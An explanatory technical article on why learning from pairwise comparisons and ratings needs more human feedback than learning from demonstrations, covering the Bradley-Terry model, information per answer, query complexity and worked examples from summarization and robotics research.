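# Why learning from comparisons and ratings takes more rounds of human feedback than learning from demonstrations, and how the gap can be narrowed

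## What are demonstrations, comparisons and ratings, and what is a round?

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods for cases in which nobody can write down a formula for what a system should do, so people supply the standard instead. A *demonstration* is a complete example of the wanted behaviour, such as a driven route or a written reply. A *comparison*, also called a pairwise preference, is a person's judgement of which of two attempts is better. A *rating* is a person's score for a single attempt, such as a thumbs up or a point on a scale. Simulated robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chat assistants have all learned from these kinds of feedback.

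Demonstrations, comparisons and ratings differ in how much effort they take from a person and how much information they give the learner. A comparison only picks one of two options, while a demonstration shows a whole piece of behaviour, so a system that learns from comparisons or ratings usually needs many more answers than one that learns by imitation. Developers of language models still collect comparisons and ratings in large numbers.

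### One task, three kinds of feedback

Suppose a reader named Ruth wants a language model to summarize long forum posts in a sentence or two. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI on almost exactly this task, using Reddit posts and feedback from hired labellers. Because Ruth is only one person, the example leaves out disagreement between people. In the study, two labellers gave the same answer to a training comparison only 72% of the time.

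To give a demonstration, Ruth reads a post and writes the summary she would have liked to get. The post and her summary are recorded as a pair. The learner then adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to each successive word of her summary, given the post. Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 such pairs without commissioning any summaries, because the people who wrote the posts had added short summaries themselves.

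For a comparison, Ruth reads two summaries of the same post and picks the better one. The record contains the post, both summaries and her choice, but not her reasons, and usually not how strongly she preferred the winner. The hired labellers also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post, and then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Stiennon and colleagues' training formula used only which summary had won. The learner uses many such records to fit a function that gives each summary a number, with higher numbers for winners than for losers.

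A rating concerns one summary at a time. In the Reddit study, labellers scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A written rubric defined some of the scores. For overall quality, 1 meant a terrible summary, 4 an okay one that "could be significantly improved", and 7 an excellent one. Stiennon and colleagues used these scores only to evaluate finished models, but they mention earlier work by Böhm and others that learned from people's ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. To learn from ratings, a model fits a function that predicts the score. If the rating is only a yes or a no, the model can fit the probability of a yes. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach among several others.

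### From verdicts to rewards

The model needs an intermediate step before it can use Ruth's verdict on two summaries, because the verdict, unlike a summary she wrote herself, doesn't show the model what to write.

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses what to do or write. For a language model, it is the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and imitation changes these probabilities directly. To learn from judgements, the learner assumes that Ruth's verdicts come from a *reward function* $r(x, y)$, which scores behaviour by how much she wants it. Nobody observes this function, and Ruth could not write it down, so the learner estimates it by fitting a *reward model* to her answers.

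Fitting it requires an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B the logistic function of their difference in reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If summary A has a reward of 2 and summary B a reward of 1, the chance that Ruth picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A difference of 3 would raise the chance to about 95%, and equal rewards would make it 50%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this to Elo points in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

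The learner adjusts the reward model to make the average loss over all recorded comparisons as low as it can. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to Ruth's actual choice. With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, if she picks A, and $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, if she picks B.

Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore determine differences in reward but never its absolute level. Stiennon and colleagues so had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of the human-written summaries. When the gap in reward is large, the formula assumes that people almost never make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

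### The usual order of training

Training a policy on rewards inferred from people's judgements is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. For language models it normally comes after a stage of imitation, and Liu and colleagues describe the whole sequence as the standard one. In the summary task it runs like this:

1. The developers train the model to imitate demonstrations, which gives a policy that already writes passable summaries.
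2. The policy writes two or more summaries of each post, and people compare them.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues started from a copy of the imitating model and added an output layer that produces a single number.
4. The policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards summaries that score well. No person takes part in this step.

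The score in step 4 carries a penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary the reward

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

in which $r$ is now the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the policy from step 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the new policy near the old one. It matters because a reward model is reliable only for the sort of text on which people gave verdicts. When the researchers let the policy move further and further from its starting point, labellers at first preferred the new summaries and then liked them less and less, until a higher score from the reward model went with a worse summary.

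*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The paper showed that the best policy under a penalised reward like the one above determines the differences in reward between replies, so the learner can write the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of the policy's probabilities and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

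### Rounds, answers, episodes and hours

A *query* is one question put to a person, and a *round* is one cycle in which the learner asks, receives the answers and updates. A round may hold one query or many thousands. One round is often not enough, because the policy changes as it learns and starts producing attempts unlike any that people have judged. Christiano and colleagues tested using only comparisons from the start of training. In the video game Pong, a simple form of table tennis, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

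The amount of feedback a system needed can mean the number of answers people gave, the number of rounds, the number of episodes the machine ran by itself, or the hours people spent. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) separate the two that are easiest to confuse. They call the total number of calls to human evaluators the *query complexity* and the number of interactions with the environment the *sample complexity*. In the summary task, an interaction is an episode in which the policy writes one summary and the reward model scores it, which takes computing time but none of Ruth's time.

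The number of queries need not grow with the number of episodes. It would if the learner asked Ruth about every summary the policy wrote, but Wang and colleagues prove that, under Bradley-Terry and similar assumptions, a learner can ask only about attempts whose reward is still uncertain. The number of queries then depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the result must be, and it does not rise with the number of episodes the reinforcement learning algorithm needs.

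Here are the four counts for the Reddit summaries and for one of the behaviours Christiano and colleagues trained, driving level with the other cars in the video game Enduro.

| | Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Enduro (Christiano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from people | 64,832 comparisons | about 1,300 comparisons |
| Rounds | at least four, one for each successive reward model | no separate rounds, since asking and updating ran side by side |
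| The machine's own practice | 1 million episodes in a training run | 4 million frames of play |
| Human time | thousands of hours | about an hour |

The Reddit summary study used about fifty times as many answers as the driving task but thousands of times as many hours. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a contractor watched two clips of one or two seconds each and needed three to five seconds to answer. Reading a post and comparing two summaries of it takes longer. Each thousand hours of work in the Reddit study accounts for nearly a minute of the average time per comparison.

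The number of rounds also doesn't determine the number of answers. Each new reward model in the Reddit study learned from all the comparisons collected up to then. The published label counts add up to about 10,800 comparisons for the first model, 41,900 for the second, 47,100 for the third and 64,700 for the last. Labellers therefore supplied about 31,000 answers between the first and second models, but only about 5,000 between the second and third. A learner that asked one question at a time would have needed as many rounds as answers. Learning from judgements primarily requires extra answers, and it requires extra rounds only to the extent that the learner has to wait for some answers before it can ask for more.

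The 64,832 comparisons were used to improve a model that had already learned from the 123,169 demonstrations, so the smaller number also doesn't mean that learning from comparisons takes less data. A fair test would have spent the same labeller time on new, high-quality demonstrations, but Stiennon and colleagues write that this was too expensive.

### The bit, and why people compare at all

The information a learner gets from an answer is usually measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Suppose Ruth thinks of a whole number from 1 to 16 and a friend tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. "Is it above 8?" leaves eight candidates whichever way she answers, and the next three questions can cut them to four, then two, then one. Each of those four answers carries one bit. "Is it 7?" would be a poor first question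 because the answer is almost certainly no, so it gives only about a third of a bit on average. If Ruth simply tells her friend the number, she gives all four bits at once.

A comparison with two possible answers is a yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit, while a demonstration is closer to telling the friend the number. Jiang and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in that scores are more informative than comparisons but harder to collect.

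Comparisons came into use because people can often give them when they cannot give better feedback. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. A person can recognise a good backflip by such a robot but would struggle to steer it through one. The same researchers found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on tasks like this, since scoring requires a person to apply the same scale from the first clip to the last. With text, the obstacle to giving demonstrations is mostly effort. Ruth could write every summary herself, but picking the better of two is quicker. Liu and colleagues write that a main reason developers move on from demonstrations is that, for many prompts, people find it much easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one.

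## How much can one comparison or rating tell?

Suppose a learner knows that Ruth prefers either short summaries or detailed ones, and considers the two equally likely. It shows her one of each and asks her to choose. If Ruth always picks the kind she prefers, her answer tells the learner which kind that is, which is one bit of information. If she picks the wrong one 5% of the time, some doubt remains, and the learner gains about 0.71 bits.

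The second figure follows from the definition of *information gain*, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward function from one answer. Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which for possible answers with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The gain from a query is the entropy of the answer, minus the entropy the answer would still have on average if the learner already knew the reward function $r$:

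$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big]$$

In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on teaching robots through comparisons, Bıyık (2022) interprets the first term as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer and the second as the person's own uncertainty when answering. In Ruth's case, the first term is 1 bit because the learner considers both answers equally likely. The second is the entropy of a 95–5 split, about 0.29 bits.

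The formula's second term is never negative, so the gain cannot exceed the entropy of the answer, which is at most $\log_2 k$ for $k$ possible answers. A comparison therefore carries at most 1 bit, or 1.58 bits if Ruth may also call a tie. A five-point rating carries at most 2.32 bits and a seven-point rating 2.81. A better learning algorithm can't raise these limits, because they depend only on how many answers Ruth can give.

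Most answers carry less than the limit. If the learner is already 99% sure that Ruth will prefer a fluent summary to a garbled one, her answer has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. But an unpredictable answer isn't always informative. Bıyık gives the example of a query whose options are identical. Ruth can only choose at random, so her answer has an entropy of 1 bit whether or not the learner knows her reward function, and the learner gains no information about that function.

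### Noise, and how often people agree

Now let Ruth give the right answer with probability $p$ on every question and the wrong one otherwise. The best the learner can do is to ask questions whose two answers look equally likely, so the first term is 1. The second is the entropy of her slips, and each answer carries at most

$$1 - H(p), \quad \text{where } H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A comparison between two options can supply at most 1 bit of information, and only if the person answering is always right. The limit falls to 0.53 bits if they are right 90% of the time, and to 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of the maximum, if they are right 75% of the time.

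Researchers can't look up Ruth's reward function to check how often she is right, so they usually report how often two people agree. Agreement depends heavily on the task. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, had people compare 300 pairs of model replies, with ties allowed. Their agreement approached 80%, above the 60–75% range that the paper uses as its benchmark. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

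Many studies instead report *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck. It is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. When raters choose between two equally common answers, 56% agreement gives a kappa of 0.12 and 80% gives 0.6. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports 0.52 for three raters who compared 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports 0.71 for three annotators following a detailed protocol with four possible labels. All three gave the same label on 70 of 100 items, which the paper cites as evidence that the task is objectively decidable. Agreement was highest where the protocol was most explicit, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the protocol was the cause.

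None of these figures is the accuracy of an individual. If two people are each right with probability $p$ on a two-way choice and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The labellers in the Reddit summary study agreed 72% of the time. By this formula, each of them was right about 83% of the time, so each answer can carry at most 0.35 bits. Treating the 72% as accuracy would give 0.14 bits and overestimate the number of comparisons needed by more than a factor of two.

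The formula can also err in the other direction, because people share mistakes. Two labellers who always pick the longer summary agree every time, even when it is worse. Labellers who want different things may also disagree without either being wrong. A majority verdict varies less than one person's, which helps to explain why the language model in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the majority 72.0% of the time when two people matched each other only 56.0% of the time.

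With enough overlapping answers, researchers can estimate each person's reliability separately. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) did this for people who compared texts by how much fear of immigration the texts expressed, using the Dawid-Skene model, which attributes disagreements to each annotator's pattern of errors. The estimated ability of the two research assistants averaged 0.697, lower than that of the two authors who also annotated. The pairs were hard, sampled from cases where a language model's scores had disagreed with earlier human comparisons. The Dawid-Skene model infers errors from disagreement, so it cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes.

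### Ten weights

Suppose Ruth's reward for a summary is its accuracy plus ten other features, such as brevity and tone, each multiplied by a weight. Accuracy has a fixed weight of 1, because doubling all the weights would leave every perfect comparison unchanged. The learner wants each of the other ten weights to one part in a hundred. There are $100^{10}$ combinations, and if all are equally likely, finding the right one takes

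$$10 \times \log_2 100 \approx 66.4 \text{ bits}$$

Dividing by the information per answer gives the smallest number of comparisons that could suffice.

| Chance that an answer is right | Most bits per comparison | Fewest comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67 |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 125 |
| 83% | 0.35 | about 190 |
| 75% | 0.19 | about 350 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 2,300 |

Twenty-four perfect seven-point ratings could do it, provided Ruth used all seven scores equally often. A demonstration contains many choices, so neither limit applies to it.

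To reach these minimums, every question would have to split the remaining possibilities evenly. Suppose the reward is accuracy plus $w$ times brevity, where the only unknown is the weight $w$, which lies between 0 and 1. Summary A is one point more accurate and summary B is two points briefer. Ruth prefers A if $1 > 2w$, so the learner can tell from her answer whether $w$ is below or above 0.5. Seven such halvings would narrow $w$ to a range less than 0.01 wide.

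If A is 1.9 points more accurate instead, the cut falls at 0.95. Ruth will probably pick A, and the learner can then discard only the top twentieth of the range. If A is 3 points more accurate, she picks A whatever $w$ is, and the learner discards nothing.

With two unknown weights, the possible values fill a square, and a comparison cuts it along a line. With three, they fill a cube, and the cut is a plane. With ten, the cut is the ten-dimensional equivalent of a plane, and its position depends on how the two summaries differ in each feature. As the remaining region shrinks, most pairs of summaries give planes that miss it, so a learner that picks pairs at random gets more and more answers it could have predicted. If the answers are noisy, they don't fully eliminate either side of the plane. When Ruth is right 75% of the time, her answer triples the odds in favour of one side.

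### Why halving the error can take four times as many answers

The table assumes the same accuracy on every question, but under the Bradley-Terry model, Ruth is least consistent when two summaries have nearly equal rewards. Once a learner roughly knows her weights, the comparisons that would narrow its estimate further are exactly those between pairs with nearly equal rewards.

*Fisher information* measures how precisely one answer can determine an unknown number. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two attempts. For a single weight $w$ and a feature difference $z$, the chance of preferring A is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-wz})$, and differentiating the log-probability of the answer twice gives a Fisher information of

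$$I = p(1-p)\,z^2$$

After $n$ such comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$, where $I$ is the information each comparison provides. When $p$ is near one half and $z = 1$, $I$ is about 0.25, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons and reaching 0.05 takes about 1,600. If the answers were perfect and each comparison split the remaining range in half, one more comparison would halve the uncertainty.

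With $d$ weights, the comparisons have to supply information about $d$ separate directions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error in the predicted difference in reward between two attempts. Then the number of comparisons needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{d}{p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating ten weights with an error of 0.1 takes about 4,000 comparisons when the choices are close to even, and about 21,000 when people pick the same side 95% of the time. The $d/\varepsilon^2$ pattern appears in many proofs about preference learning, usually with further factors.

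The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when both answers are equally likely. This is true of the identical options in the example, but their feature difference is zero, so their Fisher information is zero too. A close comparison is useful when the summaries differ a lot but their advantages nearly cancel.

### Large gaps in reward

$p(1-p)$ is about 0.2 for a reward gap of 1, 0.045 for a gap of 3, and 0.000045 for a gap of 10. Measuring a gap of 10 directly therefore takes more than 4,000 times as many comparisons as measuring a gap of 1 to the same precision. At a gap of 10, Ruth picks the worse summary about once in 22,000 answers, and we can tell that gap from a gap of 11 only by how often she does so.

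*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes a weakness in earlier guarantees to this effect. Those guarantees bound the error in predicted preferences, then convert it into an error in reward by dividing by the slope of the logistic function. That slope shrinks exponentially as the gap in reward between two replies grows, so the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$, the range of the rewards. Large gaps are common in practice. For example, if a question has only one correct answer, people will prefer a correct reply to a wrong one almost every time.

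If the learner can measure a large gap in small steps, it avoids most of the exponential growth in the number of comparisons. Suppose two summaries are 10 units apart, with nine others spaced one unit apart between them. The learner can measure the ten small gaps and add them up. Even allowing for accumulated errors, this takes about a fortieth as many comparisons as measuring the whole gap directly to the same precision.

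Chen and colleagues apply this idea to language models. Their algorithm compares new replies with replies from a second policy, and periodically replaces that policy with the best one found so far, which keeps the gaps moderate. They prove that it needs about $d R_{\max}^7 / \varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, assuming that preference probabilities are a linear function of known features. This number still grows quickly with the reward range, since a range of 10 gives a factor of ten million. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also avoids the exponential factor by optimising how often a policy's replies win, without first converting wins into rewards.

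Chen and colleagues also tested which model the compared replies should come from, using a reward model in place of human judges. When both replies in each pair came from the current policy, the policy's win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third iterations. When one reply always came from the starting model, the win rate rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small.

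Perfectly consistent answers would avoid the noise, but they would never show how much better one attempt is than another. In an example from Singh's (2021) slides *Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, one policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.1. The second wins 60% of the comparisons between their attempts, although the first earns four times as much on average. Wang and colleagues prove that if people always choose the attempt with the higher reward, however small the difference, the best policy can be impossible to identify. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes choose the attempt with the lower reward, and how often they do so indicates the size of the difference.

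### What the proof by Wang and colleagues counts

The main result of Wang and colleagues is a proof that reinforcement learning from comparisons can work with only slightly more episodes than reinforcement learning from numerical rewards. This is compatible with the findings above, because the proof concerns sample complexity, the number of episodes the machine runs, and the answers from people are needed in addition to those episodes.

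Their learner asks only about attempts whose reward is still uncertain, meaning that the reward functions consistent with the answers so far give different values for it. It has people compare each such attempt many times with one fixed reference attempt, which a random policy produced at the start. It then averages the answers and applies the inverse of the logistic function to estimate how much the attempt's reward differs from the reference's.

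The number of queries this takes is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\varepsilon)^2}$$

Here $d_R$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, and $g(\varepsilon)$ is the error in rewards that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate and still end up within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible range of reward differences. If total rewards can differ by 10, then $1/\alpha^2$ is nearly 500 million. Real tasks may need far fewer queries than this worst-case guarantee, but the proof gives no reason to expect that a few human answers will be enough. Comparing the policy against a fixed reference attempt makes the problem worse, because the policy moves further from the reference as it improves. Chen and colleagues update what the policy is compared against to prevent this.

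### How many comparisons identify a whole reward function?

A learner that only needs a good policy doesn't have to learn much of the reward function, such as whether a terrible summary is 8 or 10 points worse than a good one. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, study the harder goal of finding a *compatible* reward function, one that reproduces the person's preferences between every possible pair of attempts. Such a function could still be used if the machine later had to act in situations that its training never reached.

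They consider tasks with $S$ situations, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, and treat the reward for each action in each situation at each step as a separate unknown. They first assume that people answer without error. If the learner must write down all its questions in advance, there are tasks in which it needs at least

$$\frac{H \cdot SA\,(SA - 1)}{2}$$

comparisons, which is every pair of situation-action combinations at every step. If it can choose each question in the light of earlier answers, the minimum falls to the order of $H \cdot SA \log_2(SA)$, because the learner then only has to sort the combinations by reward.

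Choosing each comparison based on earlier answers can take far fewer comparisons than a fixed list, even in a small task. With 20 situations, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are 100 situation-action pairs to rank at each step, and a fixed list needs 49,500 comparisons. An adaptive method needs at least about 5,250, assuming every answer is correct. A hundred items have $100!$ possible orders, so finding the right one takes about 525 bits per step, and each comparison gives at most one bit.

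Drago and colleagues also prove that leaving out a single necessary comparison can produce the largest possible error. Without that comparison, the order of two combinations is unknown, and in the worst case their rewards differ by the whole range of reward. The result depends on treating the combinations as unrelated to one another. A reward model for summaries relies on the assumption that similar summaries deserve similar scores, which lets it fill many gaps but loses the guarantee.

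For answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model, Drago and colleagues first imagine a person who could state the exact probability $p$ of preferring one attempt to another. The learner could then calculate differences in reward directly, and 990 such answers would be enough in the example. Real people only give a choice, so the learner has to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. The number of repetitions guaranteed to be enough is smallest when every comparison has a $p(1-p)$ close to 1/4, meaning that the person is about equally likely to choose either attempt. The best set of questions is therefore a chain that again climbs in small steps, comparing each combination with the next one up in reward. The learner doesn't know this order at the start, so it must use some comparisons to find it. The number of answers guaranteed to be enough for the full procedure grows with the fourth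 power of the number of combinations.

Drago and colleagues call it counterintuitive that the most similar pairs should be the most useful, and suggest this may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. Bıyık instead favours questions that a person can answer with confidence. The two recommendations suit different situations. Drago and colleagues compare pairs that differ in a single step, so the size of the feature difference is fixed and only $p(1-p)$ varies. Bıyık's robot can choose pairs that differ by any amount, and it first has to tell very different reward functions apart. An easy question does that well if its answer depends on which reward function is right.

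### Ratings

A rating can carry more information than a comparison, even when it is noisy. Suppose Ruth uses all seven points of a scale equally often. She gives the score she means half of the time, a score one point too high a quarter of the time, and a score one point too low a quarter of the time. Ignoring the ends of the scale, her rating carries about $2.81 - 1.5 = 1.31$ bits, more than a perfect comparison. The advantage shrinks when people use only part of the scale. If Ruth gives only fives and sixes, her rating carries at most one bit, the same as a comparison. If she rates with a thumbs up or down and gives a thumbs up 95% of the time, each rating carries at most 0.29 bits on average.

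Whether ratings or comparisons better measure the gap between two summaries depends on how noisy the ratings are. Suppose a single rating, converted to units of reward, has a standard error of $s$. Two ratings, one for each summary, estimate the gap with a variance of $2s^2$. Two comparisons between nearly equal summaries contribute a Fisher information of 0.25 each, so together they estimate the gap with a variance of about 2. The ratings are therefore more informative if $s$ is below 1. At a reward difference of 1, Ruth would pick the better summary 73% of the time.

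This calculation assumes that errors cancel out over many answers, but some errors in ratings don't. Ruth may become stricter as the week goes on and give a 5 on Friday to a summary that would have earned a 6 on Monday. If she rated one model's summaries on Monday and another's on Friday, more ratings on the same schedule would only strengthen the evidence for a false difference. In a comparison she applies the same standard to both summaries, so the shift cancels. The learner could estimate a separate shift for each labeller and each day, but that would use up some of the information in the ratings.

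A similar problem arises if Ruth scores summaries against what she has come to expect. Her expectations rise as the policy improves, so the average score can stay at 5 while the summaries get better. A learner that pools old and new scores would then underestimate its recent progress.

Agreement on ratings can start low and improve with review. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced a public dataset of 21,362 rated replies, reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for annotators' independent first scores on helpfulness. The weighting penalises a disagreement between 0 and 4 much more heavily than one between 0 and 1. Agreement rose to 0.706 after automated checks and a review of each annotation by at least two people.

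*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a dataset of 40,476 comparisons in which people also marked how strong their preference was. The difference between 0.890 and the 0.706 for scoring doesn't show that comparing is that much more reliable, because the datasets contain different prompts and specialists made many of the comparisons. Weighted kappa also tends to be higher when the labels are widely spread, as these graded preferences were.

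A fairer test would ask people both questions about the same replies. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) comes closer to this by adding comparisons, with written reasons, to the earlier ratings. When a language model sorted the reasons, 90.1% mentioned qualities similar to those already rated, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The annotators had instructions to focus on substance, so this shows that people can use similar criteria to compare and to score when closely guided, but not which method is more accurate.

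In theory, too, the choice between comparisons and numerical labels depends on how noisy each is. Singh summarises results on optimisation and reinforcement learning in which comparisons alone suffice and the error falls at the same rate as with numerical labels, provided the comparisons are no noisier than the labels. For tasks such as regression, where the learner must output numbers, comparisons can't replace labels entirely, but they can greatly reduce how many the learner needs. The comparisons put the items in order, so the remaining labels only have to set the scale along that one-dimensional ordering.

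## How much more does a demonstration tell?

Ruth has two possible answers when she compares a pair of summaries, and seven when she scores one from 1 to 7. When she writes a summary herself, she could have written an enormous number of others. Suppose it is 40 *tokens* long, tokens being the words and pieces of words in which language models handle text, and suppose the model has 50,000 different tokens. Picking out one string of that length takes up to

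$$40 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 624 \text{ bits}$$

But nearly all of those strings are gibberish, which the model could rule out without Ruth's help. The 624 bits are an upper limit, just as one bit is for a comparison, but her summary falls much further short of its limit than a comparison does. How far short depends mostly on the information the model already had and how carefully she chose.

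### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for some behaviour, and the chance that a person picks an option grows exponentially with its reward. For a comparison between attempts A and B, the set has two members:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}}$$

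The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks good options. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and $\beta = 1$ gives the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration $D$, the set $\Xi$ contains every behaviour the person could have shown:

$$P(D) = \frac{e^{\beta r(D)}}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} e^{\beta r(\xi)}}$$

The two formulas differ only in the denominator. If people never made mistakes, the learner could infer from a comparison that $r(A) \geq r(B)$, and from a demonstration that $r(D) \geq r(\xi)$ for every other behaviour $\xi$.

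With 1,000 possible routes, a single perfect demonstration implies 999 inequalities, one for each other route. If the routes had nothing in common, a learner that could only ask for comparisons would need 999 of them to be sure of the best route, because every other route has to lose at least once. But picking out one route in 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, so comparing unrelated routes is an inefficient way to find the best one.

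Mistakes matter more when there are many options. Suppose one route is better by one unit of reward than each of 999 others, which are all equally good, and $\beta$ is 1. A person comparing the best route with any other picks the best one 73% of the time. A person giving a demonstration takes the best route with probability $e/(e + 999)$, or about 0.3%, and the demonstration carries roughly a thousandth of a bit about which route is best. If the difference is 7 units, the demonstrator takes the best route 52% of the time, and the demonstration carries 4.2 of the possible 10 bits. People may also be more reliable at one task than the other, in which case $\beta$ differs between the two.

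Other kinds of feedback fit the same scheme. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen to stop it rather than let it carry on. Jeon and colleagues treat praise and punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. On that reading, a learner could interpret Ruth's scores even as her expectations rise, provided it kept track of those expectations.

### The robot and the rug

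Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a grid with a rug in it. The reward function has three weights, for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching a goal. At first, the robot doesn't know whether any of these is good or bad.

Suppose a learning system shows a person two paths to the goal, one across the rug and one around it, and the person picks the path around it. The choice rules out every reward function that favours going on the rug, but it doesn't show whether the goal is worth reaching, because both paths reach it.

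Suppose the person demonstrates the path around the rug instead. The alternatives include paths that cross the rug, paths that graze its edge and paths that stop short of the goal. By choosing the demonstrated path over all of these, the person rules out reward functions that favour being on the rug, getting it dirty or missing the goal. In a correction, the person pushes the robot off its planned path and the robot bends the rest of the path to match. This rules out more than a comparison but less than a demonstration. Every corrected path still ends at the goal, so a correction provides no information about the goal.

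If all eight combinations of good and bad are equally likely at the start, the answers compare like this.

| Answer | Reward functions ruled out | Share left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | rug is good | 1/2 | 1 |
| Correction | rug is good, dirt is good | 1/4 | 2 |
| Demonstration | rug is good, dirt is good, goal is bad | 1/8 | 3 |

The robot could learn as much from three well-chosen comparisons as from the one demonstration. The demonstrated path is best on all three criteria, so it is consistent with weights of any size, as long as their signs are right. If the rug stretched from wall to wall, the robot still wouldn't know whether the person would rather it crossed the rug or stayed put.

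### Options that the learner has to guess

When a person compares two options, the learner knows what they chose between because it showed them both, but when they give a demonstration, it has to assume what else they could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may assume the wrong set of alternatives, which may lead it to infer the wrong reward function.

Suppose Ruth types her summaries into a form that cuts them off at 20 words, and the learner's model leaves out this limit. The model assigns a 95% chance of writing a short summary to people who like short ones, and a 5% chance to people who like long ones. If the odds that Ruth likes short summaries start even, her first short summary raises them to 19 to 1, and ten raise them to about 6 trillion to 1. But the form makes every summary short whatever she prefers, so more demonstrations increase the learner's certainty without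 providing any information about her taste in length.

The same problem arises when a person steers a robot with a joystick that can't produce the movement they want. The learner then treats a limit of the joystick as the person's preference.

### Counting tokens

A simple way to estimate how much information a text demonstration contains is to count its tokens. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this count to compare imitation with reinforcement learning. Imitation corrects the model's prediction of every token, so the information in an example grows with its length. The usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models are *policy gradient* methods, in which the model writes a whole attempt, gets one score for it, and then makes all of the attempt's tokens more or less likely. Each attempt supplies $O(1)$ bits, an amount that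 doesn't grow with its length. When attempts run to thousands of tokens, Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than imitation.

The $O(1)$ follows from the form of a policy gradient update, which multiplies the direction that would make the attempt more likely by the *advantage*, or how much better the attempt scored than average. The direction can be computed without knowing the score, so only the advantage depends on the reward function. The update therefore can't carry more information about that function than the entropy of the advantage, which is at most $\log_2 B$ bits if the advantage can take $B$ values.

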